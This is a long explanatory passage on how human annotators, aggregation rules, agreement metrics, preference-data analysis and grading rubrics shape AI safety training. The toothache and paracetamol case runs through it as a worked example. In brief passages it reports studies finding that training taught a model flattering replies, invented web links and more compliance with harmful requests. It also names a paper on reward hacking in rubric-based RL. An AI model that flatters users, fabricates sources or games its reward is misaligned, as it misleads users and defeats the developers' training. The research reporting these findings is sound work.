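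Ali and colleagues then trained models on different groups' ratings. The models differed by 3.4 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness, depending on the comparison. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on only the majority rating. Keeping every rating also leaves roughly three times as many examples to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, the result suggests that a developer could recruit a balanced group of annotators and then lose much of the benefit when it combines their ratings.

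In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. To test whether this was because people react more strongly to material about their own group, the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, but the gap barely changed. Professional training may also cause differences in ratings, though its effect is hard to separate from that of experience. Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found that Black annotators' ratings of bias in images were closer than other groups' to those of people trained in the company's policy. They had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they could not tell how much of the difference between the annotators' ratings and the trained raters' came from training and how much from experience.

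Evidence from 2026 suggests that demographics are not the main reason annotators disagree. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) summarises research in which annotators' moral values and individual habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did. Data on values and habits is expensive to collect, so demographics remain a useful proxy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts who judged the safety of AI in mental health, and traced their disagreements to professional frameworks and norms. A developer could balance a panel of clinicians by age, sex and ethnicity and still recruit from only one school of therapy.

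Outsiders can seldom check whose values shaped the labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, come with no information about annotators' demographics. Only three come with any mention of annotators' political leanings.

These findings are compatible with what Miceli and colleagues saw. The client in Sofia decided that every face must have one of seven ethnicities, and an annotator's background could affect only which one they chose. The studies of background also asked people for their own opinions, with no client to please, so differences between groups may be smaller in commercial projects, where annotators have more reason to conform.

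### What are annotators for?

Whether these differences are a problem depends on what the developer wants annotators to do. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Designers who disagree with a label can overrule it. Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they may not know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, annotators have authority only as a group. Their decisions count because they form a random or representative group, a "mini-legislature", and the developer has agreed to accept what they decide.

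Applied to the answer that gives the paracetamol figure, the roles lead to different designs:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to validate | How to aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Does this fit company policy?" | Compare labels with the designers' own, or with each other | A yes-or-no result is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this dose correct?" | Check whether annotators agree | A yes-or-no result is usually enough |
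| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this answer reckless?" | Avoid both tests, since disagreement is part of the finding | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the chatbot be able to give this answer?" | Avoid both tests, since annotators set the standard | Use a rule that can be defended as fair, perhaps majority rule |

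One argument for extension is that the chatbot is the company's product. Coyne argues that developers have property rights in it, a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. Nobody else has much claim to decide whether it should sound excited or neutral. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame its annotators for a bad rule. But it lets a small, unelected group decide matters that affect millions of people. The property argument is strong for tone but much weaker for the painkiller question, where the user bears the risk.

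Treating annotators' judgments as evidence suits questions that have a correct answer, such as Coyne's example of whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. It also gives developers a reason to recruit people with varied experience, since those exposed to a harm may notice it when others don't. But these judgments are useful evidence only if annotators know the facts or check them. Bai and colleagues noticed that their annotators often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

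Authority is most attractive where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard can settle the matter. Coyne recommends it for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but the public has a claim to be heard on whether the chatbot should decline. One objection is that the developer appoints the annotators, pays them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison holds only if the developer binds itself to do the same, and contract annotators seldom have the legal protection that makes an agency independent. The PRISM results also suggest that even a representative panel with this authority would choose a model that most people did not like best.

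The painkiller question involves all three roles because it combines a fact, a matter of tone and a dispute about acceptable risk. Coyne recommends splitting such questions and running a separate process for each part. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some practical support for this approach. When its annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with each other 69.0% and 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. But someone still has to decide how to trade safety against helpfulness, and Coyne accepts that this decision again raises the choice between extension, evidence and authority.

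### Projects that mix the roles

Coyne describes three problems that can arise when a project confuses these roles. One is self-defeat, in which parts of the design work against each other. For example, a developer might recruit a representative sample to learn what the public thinks, then drop everyone who disagrees with its own staff.

Coyne finds milder cases in the early projects. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", which is extension. But they also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, as if hiring them for knowledge the researchers lacked. Coyne's example from Anthropic is less convincing. It relies on a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which would have diluted the annotators' independent judgment, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

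Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't specify whose view to give, so the labels mix different kinds of judgment. Coyne cites the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That sentence comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which go on to define all three words and explain how to trade them off. The criticism still partly applies, because in borderline cases annotators were told to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves.

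Misattribution, which Coyne compares to laundering, means publicly misdescribing the annotators' role. A company might announce that a representative panel had set its chatbot's rules, even though its own staff had overruled the panel on every hard case. The panel would then appear to share responsibility for any harm, although the company had kept control.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow shows how easily the roles blur. Coyne classes it under evidence because annotators reported whether it had broken a rule, which looks like an objective matter. But DeepMind's researchers chose the rules, so the annotators were also extending the researchers' view of what a chatbot should not say. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged this, said they wanted users and affected groups to contribute rules in future, and warned that the method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones.

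Rewording the question may not be enough to change the annotators' role. The petrol station team had permission to use its own judgment but still tried to work out what the client wanted. Annotators who hope for more work from a developer could easily answer "What do you think?" as if the developer had asked "What would we think?" A developer that wants evidence or authority from them would have to convince them that disagreeing is safe.

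### Ten votes and two results

Suppose a developer asks ten annotators whether giving the paracetamol figure alone is harmful. Seven of them are healthy, and one of these says yes. The other three have liver disease, and all three say yes. Only four of the ten say yes, so under majority rule the answer counts as harmless.

The developer could instead work out the rate in each group and average the two. The rate is 1/7 (about 14%) among healthy people and 3/3 (100%) among people with liver disease. The average is about 57%, so the same answer now counts as harmful even though nobody has changed their judgment. This method gives each group half the total weight, so each person with liver disease counts for one-sixth of the result and each healthy person for one-fourteenth.

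More generally, if the group with liver disease has weight w, the combined rate is:

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/7

This passes 50% when w is greater than 5/12, or about 42%. Counting each annotator equally gives the group a weight of 30%, and averaging the groups gives it 50%. The right weight depends partly on the annotators' role. If their judgments are evidence of public opinion, each group's weight should match its share of the public. Far fewer than 42% of people have liver disease, so the answer would count as harmless. If their judgments are evidence about the harm itself, the three people at risk may understand it better than the other seven, which is a reason to give them more weight. Under the authority model, the weights should be fair. Majority rule is easier to defend when those who lose one vote can expect to win others than when the same small group loses every time. Under extension,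 the designers could ignore the split and apply their own view.

Group averages are fragile when the groups are small. If one of the three annotators with liver disease had voted the other way, the average would have dropped to about 40% and the answer would again have been labeled harmless. Somebody also has to choose the groups, and sorting the same ten people by age or profession could give a different result.

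Simple methods of handling disagreement between annotators are common. *Web(er) of Hate* counts 48 datasets that use simple majority rule and nine that discard items on which annotators disagree. If the painkiller developer discarded such items, the file would no longer contain the answer or any sign that three people at risk had objected to it.

### What agreement can hide

Developers often cite agreement between annotators as proof of quality. The raw percentage can mislead. Imagine two annotators who pay no attention and each label 90% of answers harmless at random. They will both say "harmless" 81% of the time and both say "harmful" 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used measure, corrects for this:

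α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The inattentive pair disagree 18% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so their alpha is 0. Perfect agreement would give an alpha of 1. The groups in Ali and colleagues' study had alphas between 0.33 and 0.44 when they rated toxicity.

Even a high alpha shows only that annotators gave similar labels. They may have seen the same thing or learned to give the expected answer. At the company in Sofia, a manager sometimes called remote annotators into the office when their labels differed. The founder valued these "alignment meetings" for standardising "everyone's understanding". This was sensible for a project that involved outlining dents on damaged cars, since the client needed consistent outlines. If similar meetings had taken place for the photographs of faces, a rise in agreement would have shown that annotators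 had learned the client's list of seven ethnicities, but not whether the list made sense.

Sparrow's developers measured how specific rules affect agreement by having annotators judge the same conversations in two ways. Annotators reached an alpha of 0.53 when asked whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific harm rules, compared with 0.37 when asked whether it had broken one general rule against harmful statements. Specific rules are easier to apply, but they also narrow what annotators look for. Of 566 conversations in which people tried to make the chatbot break the general rule, at least 19 revealed harms that no specific rule covered, so annotators following the specific rules could have agreed perfectly that those conversations were fine.

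Choosing annotators who think like the researchers does not always make them agree more with one another. Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators who had not taken the screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group did.

Low agreement doesn't always reflect honest disagreement either. Some of the 19 annotators whom Aroyo and colleagues removed had worked suspiciously fast, and their labels would have added noise. Others had given every conversation the same label. That usually suggests carelessness, but someone with a very high threshold for harm might sincerely have found all 350 conversations safe. The researchers acknowledge that separating sincere differences from error needs more work. Keeping the labels from before any meeting or correction would help in part, because an analyst could see whether annotators had agreed from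 the start or only after a manager stepped in.

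## Can the judgments hidden in labels be measured afterwards?

Most people who study a preference dataset have only a file of prompts, pairs of answers and the annotators' choices. They can't ask the annotators why they chose an answer, or compare the labels from before and after a meeting. Researchers have tried two ways of working out which values such a file contains. One is to check the choices against a list of principles. The other is to use software to find patterns in the choices and describe them in words.

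### Checking choices against a list

Buyl and colleagues start with a list of principles. Instead of asking which answer is better overall, they ask which answer fits each principle better. In the painkiller case, answer 1 (the figure) fits "be helpful" better, and answer 0 (the referral) fits "avoid professional advice" better. The two answers do equally well on "reject conspiracy theories". The researchers record each verdict, called a principle-specific preference, as 1 for answer 1, −1 for answer 0 and 0 for no difference. They argue that a narrow question leaves less room for discretion than asking which answer is "safer".

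Once every principle has a verdict, the pair falls into one of three groups. It is a consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. It is a conflict if at least one principle favours each answer, as in the painkiller case. If no principle favours either answer, the researchers call it indifference. The list determines the choice only when there is a consensus. In a conflict, the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. Under indifference, the annotator must choose without guidance from the list.

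### Twelve pairs and four measures

Suppose an annotator judges twelve pairs, and we check the choices against two principles, "avoid harm" and "be helpful". Six pairs are cases of consensus, four of conflict and two of indifference.

Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the answer that the principles counted against. If this happened in one of six consensus pairs, the arbitrariness is about 17%.

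Principle supremacy measures how often the annotator sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. If the annotator chose the safer answer in three of the four conflicts, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 0.75, and the supremacy of "be helpful" over "avoid harm" is 0.25.

A list of 21 principles has 210 possible pairings, which is a lot of supremacy figures to read. Buyl and colleagues therefore give each principle a single score, its priority, using the same logistic function that links a reward model's scores to votes:

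P(annotator sides with "avoid harm") = σ(w₁ − w₂)

Here w₁ is the priority of "avoid harm" and w₂ that of "be helpful". For a probability of 0.75, the gap between them must be ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. Chess ratings are calculated in much the same way, from games instead of conflicts. When there are many principles, no set of scores will reproduce every supremacy figure exactly, so the fitting procedure finds the best compromise, giving more weight to principles that often conflict.

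The last measure, discretion discrepancy, compares two annotators, one of whom may be a model. It ranks the principles by priority for each annotator and calculates the share of pairs of principles that the two rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 0% and fully reversed rankings give 100%. With three principles there are three pairs, so a model that reverses one of them has a discrepancy of 33%. The measure ignores how strongly each annotator favors one principle over another. If there were only two principles, a person who sides with "avoid harm" in 75% of conflicts and a model that does so in 51% would have a discrepancy of zero.

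### What two public datasets showed

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early data, whose annotators had largely used their own idea of harm, and to PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators checked answers against 19 categories of harm. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers borrowed 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on how a chatbot should behave. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o as an "oracle" to judge every pair on every principle. They showed it each pair in both orders and discarded the few cases in which the order changed the verdict.

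In one of the conflicts, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One reply asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix the résumé. GPT-4o judged the first reply better on "prioritize common good" and the second better on "be helpful". The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first reply, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second.

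Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. Where the principles agreed, annotators' general preferences went against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the PKU data. For PKU's separate helpfulness and safety labels, the rates were 20.0% and 14.0%. No principle won every conflict, but in Anthropic's data the highest-ranked were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, which makes sense for data collected to reduce harm.

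The researchers also trained reward models on each dataset and used those reward models to train two small language models with RLHF. The table shows how much each model's ranking of the principles differed from the human ranking.

| Model | Discrepancy, Anthropic data | Discrepancy, PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
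| Llama-3 after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models had learned something close to the annotators' priorities, but the language models had not, and RLHF brought them no closer. The small increases after training are within the margin of error. The PKU annotators' own helpfulness labels had a discrepancy of 25.6% with their general preferences, so both reward models came closer to the general ranking than those labels did.

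If this result holds more widely, someone who audits only the reward model could badly misjudge the finished chatbot. But Buyl and colleagues measured the language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two existing answers, whereas RLHF trains it to write answers. On Anthropic's data, Llama-3 went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. It may have been bad at this kind of question, and the answers it writes could reflect human priorities better than its choices do.

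### How arbitrary is "arbitrary"?

GPT-4o had the lowest arbitrariness of any annotator, at under 1% on both datasets. Buyl and colleagues point out that this is because they compared GPT-4o's choices with its own verdicts on the principles. For every other annotator, the measure partly reflects disagreement with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's verdicts can be disputed. In one published example, a user insists that companies shouldn't hire mentally ill people because they are unreliable. One reply asks whether a person should be reliable in a job, and the other explains why it is "a really bad idea" to hire people with untreated mental health problems for certain jobs. GPT-4o did not count "value human equality" or "support marginalized groups" in favour of either reply, though many readers would.

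Even occasional mistakes by the oracle affect the figures. Suppose GPT-4o picks the wrong side in one consensus pair in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' choices. Annotators who followed the principles perfectly would then have a measured arbitrariness of 10%. Under the same assumptions, the 28.9% measured for Anthropic's data would correspond to a true rate of about 24%.

A bigger problem is that the annotators had never seen the list of principles, which appeared two years after Anthropic published its data. The list has no principle about clarity, length or tact, so an annotator who chose the clearer of two replies could count as arbitrary, unless GPT-4o treated clarity as part of being helpful. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) suggests that going against a consensus is more like misreading or ignoring a text. That description would fit annotators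 who had the text in front of them, but these annotators were working from other instructions or their own judgment.

The word "consensus" can also mislead, because a single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 are indifferent. On both datasets, each principle was indifferent in more than half of the pairs. If GPT-4o had found only "avoid professional advice" relevant to the painkiller answers, a preference for the answer with the figure would have counted as arbitrary. The 15% to 20% share of conflicts also depends on the list of principles. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles tends to turn indifference into consensus or conflict.

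Finally, the researchers treat everyone who labelled a dataset as one annotator, so a considered balance and a disagreement can produce the same figure. In the twelve-pair example, a supremacy of 0.75 could come from one person who weighs each case and usually puts safety first. It could also come from four people who each judged one conflict, three of whom always put safety first and one of whom never does.

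Buyl and colleagues compare current practice to a "kangaroo court", a sham trial with no proper rules. Their evidence supports the milder conclusion that labels often depart from one reasonable list as interpreted by one model. Comparisons between annotators are more reliable than the absolute figures because the same model and list are used for each annotator. A developer could learn more from the method by using its own guidelines as the list, since a choice that went against them would then depart from the annotator's instructions. Outsiders can rarely run that test because they don't have the guidelines.

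### Letting the data suggest the principles

One way to avoid the problem of a borrowed list is to derive the list from the annotators' choices. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce judgments. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, looking for a short list of principles that would allow a language model to reproduce the annotators' choices.

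A model first takes each pair and the annotator's choice and suggests principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so the program groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the program counts how often the result matches the annotators' choices. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

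A model given a list of principles might reproduce people's choices only because it would have made the same choices without the list. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the answer people had rejected became the "preferred" one. They derived principles from half of the 648 pairs and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 34% of the time without the principles and 61% of the time with them, so the principles had captured something about the data that went against the model's own tendencies. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so how well a list explains the data depends partly on which model uses it.

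The researchers describe the result as a "lossy" and non-unique compression, meaning it leaves out detail and a different list might work as well. This matters to anyone using the list as evidence of what annotators believed. "Prefer the answer that mentions a pharmacist" and "prefer the more cautious answer" might predict the same votes on painkillers but would lead to different judgments about skiing.

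*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns without asking a model to guess the reason for each choice. The researchers convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences using a limited set of features, only a few of which are active for any one pair. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words. The researchers can then test whether people tend to choose answers that have it.

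Movva and colleagues found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal that complex models could pick up in seven datasets. One dataset came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote. Its users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. This is one of the clearest practical uses of these methods, because the researchers could find a value judgment in the votes and change its effect on a model, although someone still had to decide that the voters were wrong.

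### Longer answers and missing refusals

Many of the patterns concern style. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measure how closely people's choices match particular traits, such as length, politeness or confidence. A model first decides which answer in each pair shows more of the trait. The researchers then calculate a score they call strength:

strength = κ × relevance

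Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model finds a difference. Cohen's kappa (κ), like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects agreement for chance. Suppose one answer is noticeably longer in 80% of pairs, and people choose the longer answer in 60% of those. Chance would give 50%, so κ is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. The strength is κ times relevance, which is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

That is the score for length in a sample of 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and factual correctness 0.11. Voters can see headings at a glance but may not know which answer is correct, and the correctness score depends on another model's assessment of the facts, so the gap doesn't establish that voters cared more about formatting than truth. Findeis and colleagues also caution that the scores show correlation, not what annotators intended. A person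 who chose a longer answer may have wanted a detail that the shorter one lacked and put up with the extra length.

The measure is better suited to comparing groups who judged the same answers. In the MultiPref dataset, the strength for length was 0.30 to 0.32 in experts' choices, 0.37 in non-experts' choices, and 0.38 in the choices of GPT-4-Turbo, a model used as a grader. A developer who replaced the experts with GPT-4-Turbo would probably push their model somewhat more strongly towards long answers, even though nobody had decided that answers should be longer.

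Whether such patterns matter depends on what a model learns from them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* using Dolci, an open preference dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted from these how training on Dolci would change a model. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset and compared the model's answers before and after.

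For broad features of the answers, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each feature changed (R² = 0.9). They accounted for 58% for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data. The researchers used prompts from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the predictions would hold on prompts from other sources.

The analysis also suggested that Dolci would teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and after training the model did refuse fewer harmful requests. Smaller patterns included flattering replies to users' speculative ideas about physics and invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects. Bhalla and colleagues then changed the training reward to favour refusing harmful requests, which worked fairly consistently across models of different sizes. The smaller patterns were harder to remove. The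 team's best interventions reduced all four patterns it targeted, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links.

This is stronger evidence than a good description of the file, because the prediction could have been wrong. It shows what a model will learn from a set of choices, though not whether anyone intended the model to learn it. What the model will learn may be the most important thing for a developer to know before training.

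### Comparing people with model graders

The same techniques can show what changes when a model does the judging. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview judge 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. Their sparse autoencoder produced 32 features, and the descriptions of 18 of them passed a statistical test on new examples.

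People and models agreed about 70% of the time. All three models tended to favour answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to favour answers that stressed flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about six percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with people.

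The differences were larger for legal questions from Reddit. GPT-5.1 favoured advice about taking matters into one's own hands, such as filing a lawsuit or installing surveillance equipment, much less than Reddit users did. Reddit votes aren't professional annotation, and popular legal advice may be bad. But a developer who used GPT-5.1 to grade legal answers would be choosing a more cautious standard than those users did, perhaps without realising it.

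Wedgwood and colleagues also found that readable features predicted the models' choices less well than features learned with the models' verdicts as a target. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the readable features scored 0.61 to 0.66. The features learned with verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had a reliable description. A readable list of a grader's criteria can therefore omit much of what determines its choices.

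### The same choice for different reasons

All of these methods start with a choice and infer what might explain it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically. Anyone who knows students can dismiss alphabetical order as the reason, but a standard preference model treats every difference between the options as a plausible cause.

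Language models can supply sensible explanations for people's choices because they have learned a lot about what usually motivates people. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. It produced 4,469 different reasons, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. Clarity applied to 48% of the choices, thoroughness to 39% and accuracy to 29%.

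The researchers then asked 50 people why someone else had preferred an answer. These people selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" only about 8% of the time. This shows that outsiders find the explanations believable, but the people who had made the original choices took no part, so nobody could check whether the explanations were true.

Wojtowicz and colleagues asked people to check a program's account of their preferences. In two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the program inferred preferences from each choice and stated them in words. Some participants could keep or remove each statement, and others could change it. Their corrections improved predictions of choices the program had not been given, so the corrections contained information that the original choices alone did not. The method requires asking people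 when they make their choices, so it can't be applied to an old file of labels. It may also be harder to apply to chatbot answers, where the 15 preferences the program named captured about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with roughly 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

The instruction an annotator was following is just as hard to recover. Three annotators might all choose the answer that gives the paracetamol figure. The first believes that adults deserve a straight answer. The second would have preferred the referral, but the guidelines put helpfulness first. The third expects the others to choose the figure and doesn't want a low agreement score. An analyst would record all three choices as votes for helpfulness. But a user who objected to the result would have a complaint about the annotator's values in the first case, the developer's guidelines in the second and the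 supplier's monitoring in the third.

Statistics can sometimes narrow down why the priorities reflected in labels changed. If the measured priority of helpfulness jumped on a particular date, a change in the guidelines would be a likely cause. But the analyst would need dated labels, and would still have to ask the developer what had changed. Someone who noticed that InstructGPT's training and evaluation labels reflected different priorities, but didn't know that the instructions differed, might reasonably conclude that the annotators had changed their minds.

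### Answers that nobody offered

An annotator can only choose between the answers on the screen, so Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those that annotators actually express. If both answers to every medical question contained a dose, no analysis of the votes could show what annotators thought about withholding one. A weak result for some value may mean that annotators didn't care about it, or that they never had the chance to choose it.

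Razeghi takes this argument further by pointing out that a model in use isn't limited to two prepared answers. It can ask whether the person with toothache has liver disease, refuse to reply, or give a lower figure with a warning. Each option applies "be helpful" and "avoid harm" differently, and a file of fixed pairs can't show how often the model will choose it. Conversations make the problem worse because the model's first reply affects what the user says next.

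To make the point precise, Razeghi compares the average harm of the answers in a file with the average harm of the answers a model produces for the same prompts:

|harm in use − harm in the file| ≤ 2 × L × TV

L is the highest possible harm score. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of answers differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their proportions.

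Suppose half the answers in the file give only the paracetamol figure and half give only the referral. In use, the trained model gives only the figure 30% of the time, gives only the referral 30%, and asks about liver disease the other 40%. The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so TV, which is half their sum, is 0.4. If we score an answer 1 for harm when it gives only the figure and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.5 in the file and 0.3 in use. The gap of 0.2 is well below the limit of 0.8. The formula guarantees a small error when the file closely resembles what the model produces, but when it doesn't, the error can be large, though it need not be.

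Razeghi argues from theory and reports no new experiment, but identifies a real weakness in any audit that examines only the preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues avoided part of this problem by examining the trained model's answers, but somebody or something then had to judge those answers. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to score the flattering replies about physics from 1 to 7.

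## What do people decide when they write rubrics and principles for a model to apply?

If people ask GPT-5.5 to score flattery from 1 to 7, the meaning of a 4 depends on the model's interpretation. A rubric leaves less room for interpretation because it lists separate criteria, while a constitution or model specification leaves more because its terms are general. In both cases, people write down in advance the judgments that annotators would otherwise make one answer at a time.

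### How criteria become a reward

Suppose the user with toothache adds that one cheek has begun to swell, which can be a sign of a spreading infection. A dentist writes three criteria and assigns points to each. The model writes two answers, both in plain language. Answer A tells the user to get urgent care but doesn't mention doses. Answer B explains how much paracetamol is safe but doesn't mention urgent care. A model grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the points earned divided by the 10 available.

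| Criterion | Original points | Points after a swap | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care | 5 | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Gives safe dose information | 3 | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | Met | Met |
| Reward with original points | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reward after the swap | | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Swapping the points for urgent care and dose information reverses the ranking, even though the answers and the grader's verdicts stay the same. The points for plain language don't affect the ranking because both answers earn them.

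Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. For A and B alone, the average is 0.6. Training on the original points therefore teaches the model to send people like this user to urgent care, while training on the swapped points teaches it to give them a dose.

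Rubric writers also decide whether to include penalties. Suppose the dentist takes off 4 points for discouraging the user from seeking care, and answer B does this. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rule used in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test conversations. The rule adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points, and divides by the total positive points available. Under this rule, answer B drops from 0.5 to (5 − 4)/10, or 0.1.

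*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that gives credit for avoiding bad behaviour and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 14. Answer A gets 11/14 (about 0.79) and answer B gets 5/14 (about 0.36). The gap between them is 0.43, compared with 0.6 under HealthBench's rule, so the choice of denominator affects how much a penalty matters.

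### What to count, and how much

Few developers explain how they chose their criteria and weights. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, is an exception. It uses exactly 30 criteria per case because, in a pilot, shorter lists missed important content and longer ones spread the evaluation across minor details. Every criterion has equal weight, which would make the two toothache answers tie. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious different errors are.

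Zheng and colleagues also set a threshold below which an answer earns nothing. They asked physicians to write answers to 285 cases and had other physicians grade them. The answers met 34% of the criteria on average, or about 10 out of 30, so they set the threshold at 10. This gives a clear, reproducible basis for a number that could have been arbitrary. But the physicians' answers missed about two-thirds of the criteria, and the average alone can't show whether the physicians wrote too little or a good answer doesn't need to meet every criterion.

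Each criterion needs a threshold too. If answer B said "see a dentist if the swelling gets worse", a lenient grader might count that as advising urgent care, which would raise B's reward from 0.5 to 1.0, well above answer A's. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research on assessment in which vague criteria led people to interpret rubrics inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression.

### Who counts as an expert

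Some projects rely on the writers' credentials. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one benchmark written by 182 legal and financial professionals and another whose 38 experts were forbidden to use AI. It also summarises a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones made graders about 27% more accurate.

Other projects ask a model to write the rubric as if it were an expert. *CLR-voyance* (2026) tells a model that it is "an expert clinician" and asks for at least one criterion for each of five qualities, such as accuracy and communication. A reader who saw only the finished rubric might assume a clinician had written it.

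Many rubrics are written partly by models and partly by people. When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench conversations for Japan, specialist physicians accepted a model's proposed text for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4%. The drafts may have been good, or the physicians may have been inclined to accept whatever text they were shown. To check, the researchers asked two other physicians to review each case without knowing who or what had written the text. They approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, though they too were reviewing a finished draft.

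Expertise also helps with some of these decisions more than others. In Coyne's terms, a dentist's view is good evidence about safe doses and dangerous swellings. But whether plain language should be worth 2 points or 4 depends partly on what patients need, and patients could reasonably expect a say in that.

### A handbook for rubric writers

*ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how people wrote the rubrics for its benchmark, which tests AI agents on web research and travel planning. Six in-house experts worked from a handbook, in Chinese and English, that explained the task and how the agent should behave on each query. Each criterion had to be a single claim that someone could check independently, with an explicit condition for passing. The handbook also included worked examples of scoring, a format for criteria about the agent's use of tools, and a note on how the researchers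 would use the experts' work.

The researchers disclose more than most projects do, but they describe the handbook without publishing its text. Outsiders can therefore learn that it defined the intended behaviour for each query, but not what that behaviour was.

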